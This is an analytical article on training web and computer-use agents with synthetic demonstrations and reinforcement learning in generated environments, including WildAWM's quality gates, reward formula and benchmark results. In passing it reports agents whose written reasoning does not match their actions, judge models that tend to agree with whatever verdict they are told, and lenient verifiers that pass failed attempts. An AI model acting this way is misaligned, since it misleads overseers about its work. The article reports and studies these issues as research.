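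Neither paper reports its base model's web scores, which are needed to calculate the usual share of the gap closed. MolmoWeb's data experiments allow a similar calculation, with a model trained on 1% of the data as the baseline. With a limit of 30 steps, an early version scored 44.5% on WebVoyager after training on 1% of the data and 68.5% after training on all of it, while Gemini, the teacher, scored 74.4%. The other 99% of the data therefore closed 80% of the remaining gap. On Online-Mind2Web, it closed 44%. A model trained on 1% of the data has probably learned the required format, so formatting should inflate these figures less than it did in VisualAgentBench.

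### Machine demonstrations taught more than human ones

In VisualAgentBench, training closed the largest share of the gap where a prompted model had supplied the data, but each environment had a different main data source. Gupta and colleagues compared sources on the same tasks, collecting 2,700 trajectories from people and 2,700 from Gemini. Training on the Gemini trajectories gave a score of 53.0% on WebVoyager, compared with 35.4% for the human ones. It also gave higher scores on Online-Mind2Web (16.8% vs. 9.0%) and DeepShop (24.4% vs. 19.8%).

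They suggest that people take detours on unfamiliar sites, while a model reading a page's outline goes straight to the right link. People also scroll by varying amounts, whereas the synthetic sessions always scroll by one screen. Consistent demonstrations are easier to copy, although the detours might have helped a model learn to recover from mistakes.

The recording tool struggled to match actions with screenshots, and a model had to write the reasoning for the human sessions afterwards, so the result doesn't show that people are worse at using websites. OpenCUA's success with human recordings suggests that careful processing can overcome some of these problems.

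### The teacher's ceiling

A model that only imitates a teacher can't easily learn to do something the teacher never does, and the Fara1.5 researchers describe the teacher as an upper bound for their kind of training. Their 9-billion-parameter model, trained on GPT-5.4's sessions, scored 63.4% on Online-Mind2Web, against the teacher's 83.4%. On an updated WebTailBench, it reached the right final result on 32.3% of tasks, against the teacher's 57.4%. A 27-billion-parameter version scored 72.3% on Online-Mind2Web, so part of the 9-billion-parameter model's shortfall came from its size.

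A teacher model limits its student's performance more when the teacher has to complete the task itself, as it does for web agents. In CoSyn, Claude wrote the code for the charts, so it didn't need to read them, and in MMAT-1M, GPT-4o received the correct answers.

Filtering can loosen the limit a little. If a teacher succeeds on 60% of attempts and the student is trained only on those, the student might learn to succeed more consistently. But filtering also skews the data towards easy tasks. In the Fara-7B pipeline, verifiers approved 43% of attempts at the simple tasks from one large web index, but at first only 3% of attempts to book flights. Microsoft raised the flight-booking figure to 11% by switching to a more reliable browser service. About 70% of the final trajectories came from the exploration method, whose tasks took only five or six actions on average.

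Verifier errors also do more damage on hard tasks, where fewer attempts succeed. Microsoft's verifiers wrongly approved 16.7% of failed attempts and wrongly rejected 18.4% of successful ones. If half of all attempts succeed, about 17% of the approved sessions the student learns from are failures. If only a fifth succeed and the error rates stay the same, 45% are failures.

A capable teacher model can also take shortcuts that make poor demonstrations for a small model. GPT-5.4, the teacher in *Fara-1.5*, could jump straight to a page of search results by writing a complicated web address. *Fara-1.5* reports that its designers banned this because small models struggle to imitate it and because it skips the clicking they need to learn.

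### States the teacher never visited

A model trained on demonstrations learns what to do on the pages its teacher reached. After a mistake, it may reach a page that no demonstration covers, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

If a student has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step and, in the worst case, does nothing useful after the first one, the expected number of wasted steps in a task of T steps is the sum of 1 − 0.99ᵗ for t from 1 to T. This is about two steps in a 20-step task and 37 in a 100-step task. A student that recovered immediately would waste an average of only 0.2 steps in the 20-step task and one in the 100-step task.

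MolmoWeb shows the milder form of this problem. It sometimes goes back a page after a wrong turn, but it can also keep clicking the same spot or scrolling a page that no longer moves. Adding some randomness to its choice of actions raised its WebVoyager score from 61.4% to 68.5%, partly by breaking such loops. With four attempts per task, at least one succeeded on 94.7% of tasks, compared with 78.2% for a single attempt. As with the OpenCUA models, many of its failures are on tasks it can complete in another attempt, and Gupta and colleagues suggest using reinforcement learning to learn from the successful attempts.

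Fara-7B's training data has a larger gap because its teacher never logged in to a site or completed a purchase, so the data includes neither those steps nor anything that follows them. Microsoft built six artificial applications for Fara1.5 that do involve such actions. Fara-7B completed 18.8% of the tasks in these applications, while Fara1.5-9B, which had trained in them, completed 71.8%, close to its teacher's 79.4%. Fara1.5-9B also had a better base model and teacher, so the missing training data explains only part of the difference.

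### Style without skill

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), an early study, gave reasons to doubt that imitation could close the gap. It found that open models trained on a proprietary model's answers picked up its style and followed instructions better, but improved little in factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. Human raters had trouble noticing these weaknesses. The study concluded that the real competitive advantage was a powerful base model.

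Later work changed both the training data and how success was measured. Fara-7B and MolmoWeb learned from actions in a working browser, and their designers discarded attempts that appeared to fail. Selecting the right filter on a shopping site takes more than a confident writing style, so the models' gains must include some skill. But the automatic judges were still too lenient, and MolmoWeb's written thoughts don't always match its behaviour. For example, it may write that it needs to type some text and press Enter, then press Enter without typing anything.

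The study's point about base models has held up better. On four WebVoyager sites, Qwen3.5-9B scored 73.4% after training on only a small amount of data from other sites, while the fully trained Fara1.5-9B scored 89.8%. Fara1.5-9B apparently had much of its ability before it was trained on Microsoft's main data. Synthetic demonstrations seem to work best on a model that can already do part of the task.

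### Dependence on proprietary teachers

CoSyn, MMAT-1M, Fara-7B and MolmoWeb all relied on proprietary models to produce their data. MolmoWeb has open weights, data and code, but it was still trained mostly on data produced with Gemini. Owners of proprietary models commonly forbid customers from using the output to build competing models, so a developer may need permission as well as money to produce training data this way.

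This became a public dispute on 23 February 2026, when Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic said this breached its terms of service and regional restrictions. It described distillation itself as widely used and legitimate, and Fortune (2026) asked where the alleged misconduct ends and standard industry practice begins.

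The Decoder's *Anthropic accuses Deepseek, Moonshot, and MiniMax of stealing Claude's AI data* reports that Anthropic attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, which it said had sought Claude's reasoning steps and material for reinforcement learning. Anthropic attributed more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, aimed at skills including tool use, programming and agents' reasoning, and more than 13 million to MiniMax. These figures are Anthropic's own, and it is unclear whether any of the three companies has answered the claims in detail.

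If the accusation is correct, it affects how to interpret the gap on computer tasks, because Moonshot AI and MiniMax made several of the leading open-weight models for those tasks. The alleged number of exchanges is large enough to matter, given that Fara-7B's trajectories contain about a million steps in total, though an exchange with Claude could be anything from one step to a long conversation. But the number of exchanges does not show how much they improved any model, so Claude's contribution to Kimi's scores could be large or very small.

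Distillation may also help open-weight models follow the frontier more easily than overtake it, because a teacher model has to exist before anyone can copy it. The teacher's owner can try to slow this by blocking accounts or hiding the model's reasoning.

Developers can avoid the problem by using open-weight models as teachers and judges. *Generated Data for Training Web Agents*, a summary by DeepLearning.AI, describes a project in which researchers used the open-weight Qwen3-235B to judge web sessions, then fine-tuned a model with 1.7 billion parameters on the 10,500 sessions it approved. Because the best open-weight models were only months behind the best proprietary ones by late 2026, giving up a proprietary teacher may only slightly lower the best performance a trained model can reach.

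## WildAWM: reinforcement learning in synthetic computers

A model trained on demonstrations rarely outperforms the model that produced them, which has usually been proprietary. In October 2026, WildAWM, a project from Microsoft Research and three American universities, tried to get around both limits. Open-weight models designed its synthetic computers and wrote the tasks and the programs that grade them. The trained models then learned partly from their own attempts.

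*Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training raised a 35-billion-parameter model's average score from 42.8 to 53.4 on eight tests it had not trained for. GPT-6 Astra averaged 73.1, so training closed 35% of the gap. Most of the gain came on moderately difficult tasks, and scores on the hardest tasks barely changed.

In its report on Echoverse, a similar project, Microsoft (2026) argues that live websites can't supply enough of the graded, resettable attempts that reinforcement learning needs.

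### From single services to a whole computer

WildAWM's forerunner, *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, February 2026), used GPT-5 to generate 1,000 small environments, such as a shop or a travel service, for about 57 cents each. Each environment is a program with a database behind it, and the agent works entirely in text by calling the program's functions.

Training in these environments raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 53.8 to 65.9 on BFCLv3, a test of function calling. The gain was 26.7 points on the simplest tasks and 1.1 on the hardest.

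Wang, Xu and colleagues also tried an open-weight generator, Qwen3.5-122B. It worked, but a judge model found bugs in all of its environments, compared with 83% of GPT-5's. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 60.0 on BFCLv3 when code alone marked its work in training, and 65.9 when code and a GPT-5 judge marked it together. WildAWM uses an open-weight generator and sets the reward by code alone, so its designers had to find the faulty marking programs before training.

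### Building a computer day by day

WildAWM generates a whole personal computer, which an agent can operate in three ways. It can click and type on the screen, run commands and scripts on the command line, or call services such as email and calendars through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to other software. The generator is GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, running in a harness called OpenCode. It builds each computer in four steps:

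1. It invents a person with a job, named contacts, favourite websites and several storylines that last for days. A judge model rejects people who are too similar to earlier ones. One of those accepted is Lars Petersen, a freelance audio-visual technician in Minneapolis who is installing a wall of screens in a sports bar.
2. It plans the person's days one at a time, first inspecting the computer as the previous day left it. On day 1, for example, Lars gets the bar owner's approval and orders the screens.
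3. It writes a program that carries out the day's plan by adding messages, database records and files. If the plan needs a service that doesn't exist yet, the generator writes one and adds it to a shared library.
4. The system runs this program twice from the same starting point. It keeps the day only if both runs give identical results and every website and service still works. Another agent then compares the result with the plan.

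This produced 36 people and 640 saved states, one for each day of each person's life. A task can start from any state, and the system can restore that state after every attempt. By the last day, a computer holds about 171,600 database records and 50 local files on average.

Most of those records probably came with the websites, which are the WebHarbor project's ready-made copies of 15 real sites, including Amazon and Booking. A saved state averages 59 megabytes, and each new day adds only about 31 kilobytes.

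### The surge-protector task

On day 7, Lars needs surge protectors for an equipment rack at the bar. The task has five parts:

1. Through the messaging service, the agent confirms that the bar's owner has approved the order.
2. On the command line, it writes and runs a script that compares an inventory spreadsheet, a parts list and a PDF of specifications, then saves a ranked shortlist.
3. On the screen, it signs in to the copy of Amazon and puts the best unit in the cart. Two products match on every listed specification, so it has to use the photographs to pick the white one with a digital display.
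4. On the command line, it writes a note recording the choice.
5. Through the messaging service, it tells Lars's assistant which unit it chose.

Four programs grade the outcome by checking for the shortlist, a new row in the cart's database, the note and the message. No program checks the first part of the task, reading a message, because it changes nothing on the computer.

The task also has a flaw, because the owner's message appears to be about the screens and not the surge protectors. It approves "4x QN90C" and mentions the bezel. A careful agent might ask Lars before buying anything. WildAWM's quality checks test whether agents can complete a task and whether programs can grade it, so a task with a doubtful premise can pass.

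### Five quality gates

Before accepting a task, the system has agents attempt it six times, three of them with a hint. It draws these agents from 18 combinations of three open-weight models (GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax M3) and six harnesses. Three judges assess every attempt: the marking programs, a language model that reads the evidence, and an agent that inspects the computer before and after. The task must then pass five gates:

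- **Judge consistency:** All three judges must agree on all six attempts, as they did for the surge-protector task.
- **Initial unsatisfaction:** The marking programs must reject the untouched computer. All four did.
- **Solvability:** At least one attempt must succeed, and successful attempts must use the screen, the command line and the services. One of the three attempts with a hint succeeded.
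- **Difficulty:** If all three attempts without a hint succeed, the task is too easy. None did, so the system labelled this one hard.
- **Counterfactual probe:** Language models tend to agree with what people tell them. The system therefore tells the judging agent that the opposite verdict is correct and asks it to look again. The agent stood by its verdict and left the marking programs alone.

A task that fails a gate goes back to the generator with the reasons, for up to two rounds of revision. In total, 341 tasks passed, 273 hard and 68 medium. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reports in *「假电脑」教AI用电脑，出的题连GPT-6 Astra都做不对* that the process began with 2,551 sketches. Many of these probably never reached the gates, because the generator proposes up to four sketches at a time and develops only those least like existing tasks. Wang and colleagues report a 53% acceptance rate, presumably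 counting only the sketches that were developed.

The researchers measured each gate's contribution by generating new training tasks without it and fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on demonstrations of those tasks. The table's middle column gives the average score on Online-Mind2Web, QwenClawBench and OSWorld-Verified. The last column gives the success rate on WildAWM tasks kept out of training.

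| Training data | Three outside tests | WildAWM tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 29.5 | 0.4% |
| All five gates | 35.3 | 21.6% |
| Without judge consistency | 28.8 | 3.8% |
| Without initial unsatisfaction | 31.1 | 3.1% |
| Without difficulty | 32.6 | 7.6% |
| Without counterfactual probe | 32.7 | 13.6% |
| Without solvability | 33.7 | 15.9% |

The full set of gates did best on both measures. Without the judge-consistency gate, training did not improve results on the outside tests, probably because faulty marking lets failed attempts into the demonstrations.

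The result for initial unsatisfaction is harder to believe. Accepted tasks needed an average of only 0.05 revisions to pass that gate, yet removing it cut success on WildAWM tasks from 21.6% to 3.1%. The newly generated data may also have been worse in other ways. On OSWorld-Verified alone, the model trained with all five gates scored slightly lower than the untrained model and lower than three of the five reduced versions. The table is reasonable evidence that checking helps, but weak evidence about which checks matter most. It also covers only imitation learning, and faulty marking could do more harm in reinforcement learning, where marking sets the reward directly.

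The finished marking programs seem fairly reliable. On 100 attempts, they agreed with the majority of three judge models 95% of the time, and with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each 92% of the time. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 attempts that public benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong. These results are not directly comparable, because Qian measured errors among failure verdicts, while WildAWM measured agreement with model judges on tasks it had already selected for such agreement.

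### A warm start, then groups of attempts

Wang and colleagues set aside 100 tasks for demonstrations, 208 for reinforcement learning and 33 for testing. They trained two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen3.5-4B.

Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the Qwen models to imitate successful attempts by GLM-5.2, which tried each of the 100 demonstration tasks four times. They used at most one success per task. Without this warm start, the larger Qwen model solved 5.7% of WildAWM tasks in one attempt and the smaller one 0.4%, so most groups of attempts in reinforcement learning would have failed completely, wasting most of the computation.

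The next stage used group-based reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts the same task several times and learns from the differences between its attempts. Each training step covers eight tasks, with at least four attempts at each for the larger model. The reward for an attempt is:

r = min{1, V + (0.1 / N) × Σ vᵢ}

Here N is the number of checks, vᵢ is 1 if the attempt passes check *i* and 0 if it fails, and V is 1 only if it passes them all. A complete success earns 1, and an incomplete attempt earns 0.1 times the fraction of checks it passes. If the agent puts the right surge protector in the cart and writes both files but omits the message, it passes three of four checks and earns 0.075. A malformed command ends the attempt and earns −1.

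Training then compares each reward with the others for the same task:

A = (r − μ) / σ

where μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. A positive A, called the advantage, makes the actions in that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely.

Suppose four attempts earn 1, 0.075, 0 and 0. Their advantages are 1.73, −0.46, −0.63 and −0.63, so training discourages even the near miss. If the rewards are instead 0.075, 0, 0 and 0, the near miss has an advantage of 1.73, the same as the full success in the first case. Partial credit therefore affects training mainly when every attempt fails.

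If all four rewards are equal, σ is zero and there is usually nothing to learn. The system then makes up to eight more attempts to look for a different reward, unless all four attempts succeeded.

### Large gains on websites, small gains on long tasks

The table gives the larger model's results on the eight outside tests. The two "claw" tests are for personal assistants in the style of the agent program OpenClaw. The figure for OSWorld 2.0, the test of long office workflows, is a partial score.

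| Test | Tasks | Before | After | GPT-6 Astra | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Copied websites | 53.5 | 67.3 | 74.3 | 66% |
| QwenClawBench | Personal assistant | 57.9 | 61.4 | 65.2 | 49% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Live websites | 69.6 | 80.8 | 92.8 | 48% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Short desktop tasks | 33.2 | 49.2 | 71.3 | 42% |
| CUA-Gym | Generated desktop and web tasks | 53.7 | 66.0 | 83.6 | 41% |
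| ClawEval | Personal assistant | 38.0 | 54.7 | 80.3 | 39% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Long workflows | 13.2 | 21.7 | 60.8 | 18% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long computer tasks | 23.6 | 26.3 | 56.6 | 8% |
| Average | | 42.8 | 53.4 | 73.1 | 35% |

The 4-billion-parameter model also improved on all eight tests. Its average rose from 21.8 to 30.0, closing 16% of its gap with GPT-6 Astra. Its OSWorld 2.0 score barely changed, from 0.9 to 1.0.

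The share for QwenClawBench means little, because the gap was only seven points and Claude Opus 5 scored below the untrained Qwen model. The gain on Agents' Last Exam was under three points on 99 tasks, which could easily be chance.

The researchers also sorted the outside tasks into quarters by how many frontier models could solve them. The larger model's success rate rose by 8.6 points on the easiest quarter, 19.9 on the second, 12.2 on the third and 0.3 on the hardest. The gain on the easiest quarter was probably limited because the model had little room to improve there.

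The hardest quarter consists mostly of tasks from OSWorld 2.0 and Agents' Last Exam. The untrained model and its trained versions each solved four to seven of this quarter's tasks from those two tests, while GPT-6 Astra solved 18. The training method may help explain the lack of progress. GLM-5.2 also struggles with these tasks, and reinforcement learning can't reward a model for solving a task it never solves. The solvability gate also limits the training set to tasks that at least one of three open-weight models could solve. Even so, GPT-6 Astra completed only about 60% of the WildAWM test tasks, so the generator can produce tasks that challenge a much stronger model.

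### How much came from the teacher

On the outside tasks that every version attempted, the larger model's success rate was 38.7% before training, 46.2% after the warm start and 48.4% after reinforcement learning. The warm start, which used at most 100 demonstrations, therefore supplied about three-quarters of the gain. GLM-5.2, the teacher, scored 54.5%.

Skipping the warm start lowered the average on the eight tests from 53.4 to 48.1, so reinforcement learning alone produced about half the full gain. It raised the OSWorld 2.0 score only from 13.2 to 13.5.

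Even without a teacher, fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts achieved about 60% of the full gain, raising its success rate on the shared tasks to 44.6%. GLM-5.2 seems to have contributed mainly a different way of working, with more switching between the screen, the command line and services. The model switched between consecutive actions 18.4% of the time before training, 24.7% after imitating GLM-5.2 and 15.8% after imitating itself.

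Reinforcement learning helped most on tasks that needed more steps. Across WebArena, CUA-Gym and OSWorld-Verified, the warm-started model and the fully trained model solved similar shares of tasks within 40 steps (34.9% and 36.8%). Between 40 and 120 steps, the warm-started model solved another 9.7% of tasks, while the fully trained model solved another 17.0%.

Some of this may come from fewer overlong responses. After the warm start, 24.3% of attempts included a response of at least 8,000 tokens, and reinforcement learning cut that to 9.1%. During training, a response that reached the limit of 8,192 tokens counted as malformed and received a reward of −1.

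Removing partial credit from the reward lowered the average by 2.3 points, and removing the penalty for malformed commands lowered it by 1.2. The eight tests have about 1,400 tasks in total, so differences this small could be partly chance. The effect of the warm start is too large to dismiss as chance.

WildAWM also may not make open-weight models independent of proprietary ones. According to 机器之心, the researchers used only open models to avoid suspicion of indirect distillation. But two of the three models that tested the tasks came from DeepSeek and MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of copying Claude. If the accusation is correct, some of Claude's abilities may have reached WildAWM indirectly.

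### One harness for every model

Wang and colleagues ran every model in OpenCode, with added tools for the screen and services. This setup gives all the models the same conditions, but it seems to lower some scores considerably. On OSWorld-Verified, Claude Opus 5 scored 74.6% in OpenCode, while *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) lists it at 83.4%. GPT-5.5 scored 61.5% in OpenCode and 78.7% in the results published with CUA-Gym.

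The open-weight model's score may have dropped even more. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 33.2 before training and 49.2 after, while its predecessor, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, scored 54.5 in Qwen's own results. The researchers used a sample of 99 tasks and compressed the open-weight models to save computation, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the 21-point gap between the untrained model and its predecessor.

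A weak harness can inflate the share of the gap closed by lowering both the frontier score and the model's starting score. If the frontier score on OSWorld-Verified were 83.4 instead of GPT-6 Astra's 71.3, the share would fall from 42% to 32%. When the starting score is too low, learning to use the harness counts as learning to make better decisions, as with the formatting problem in VisualAgentBench. The tasks in all eight outside tests were new to the model, but it had trained in the same harness.

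### A teacher that cannot see

Z.ai's product page, *GLM-5.2*, lists text as the model's only input. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, writes that Z.ai's separate vision model, GLM-5V-Turbo, is not open-weight. GLM-5.2 therefore can't process the photographs of the surge protectors directly and has to send them to a vision tool, which describes them in words.

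That tool runs on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is also the larger of the two models being trained. The teacher's demonstrations therefore show this model how to query another copy of itself about a picture's contents, even though it can process the picture directly.

Training also reduced the model's use of tools for operating the graphical interface, from 16.3% of its actions before training to 4.3% after the warm start and 1.6% after reinforcement learning. Its teacher, GLM-5.2, used these tools for 13.6% of its actions. Using code and services instead is often sensible, since a script can read a spreadsheet more reliably than a model can read a screenshot. But the shift means WildAWM provides better evidence about choosing actions on a computer than about choosing them from images.

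### CUA-Gym: more tasks and a proprietary generator

In *CUA-Gym* (May 2026), Wang, Lu and colleagues used a similar approach on a much larger scale, generating 32,112 tasks in 110 environments (16 desktop applications and 94 imitation websites). The WildAWM paper lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model behind this data, and Sonnet also supplied 3,578 demonstrations for the warm start.

In WildAWM, one generator writes both the task and its marking programs, and the gates check for problems afterwards. CUA-Gym divides this work between two agents. The first creates the computer's starting state and a finished version of the task. The second writes the marking program without seeing the first agent's scripts, and the program must score the starting state 0 and the finished version 1. A single agent doing both jobs might write a program that only checks whether the computer matches what the agent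 itself built.

On OSWorld-Verified, training raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 54.5% to 62.1%, closing 31% of its gap with GPT-5.5. It raised the 397-billion-parameter version from 62.2% to 72.6%, closing 63% of its gap. The two models gained only 3.7 and 2.0 points on WebArena, whose sites were not in the training data. WildAWM gained 13.7 points there, but it used a newer model, a different harness and a subset of the tasks.

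CUA-Gym's model scores 62.1% on OSWorld-Verified and WildAWM's scores 49.2%, but CUA-Gym's started 21 points higher and gained about half as much. Its higher final score therefore doesn't show that its training data is better.

The warm start helped much more in WildAWM than in CUA-Gym. In CUA-Gym, the smaller model scored about 53% after imitating Sonnet, slightly below its score before training, so reinforcement learning produced the entire gain. In WildAWM, imitation produced most of the gain. One likely reason is that the Qwen model could already work from screenshots, as CUA-Gym required, but had to learn to combine tools in OpenCode, WildAWM's harness. If so, a good part of WildAWM's improvement came from learning to use the harness.

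Wang, Lu and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 generated tasks. The largest set gave the best results, with no sign of levelling off. In a separate experiment using demonstrations, spreading the same amount of data over 80 environments instead of 10 helped modestly, and doubling the data across the 80 environments helped more. They conclude that more data can't replace variety, but they did not test the larger amount of data in only 10 environments.

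Microsoft's *Echoverse* used only twelve environments but built them in much greater detail than WildAWM's. Training in them raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score from 36.5% to 67.1%, within 14 points of GPT-5.4. That closed at least 68% of the initial gap with GPT-5.4, although the result is hard to compare with WildAWM's average over eight outside tests.

Expanding WildAWM to CUA-Gym's size of 32,000 tasks would be expensive with its current method. The generator read about 70 million tokens per task on average, so that many tasks would require more than two trillion.
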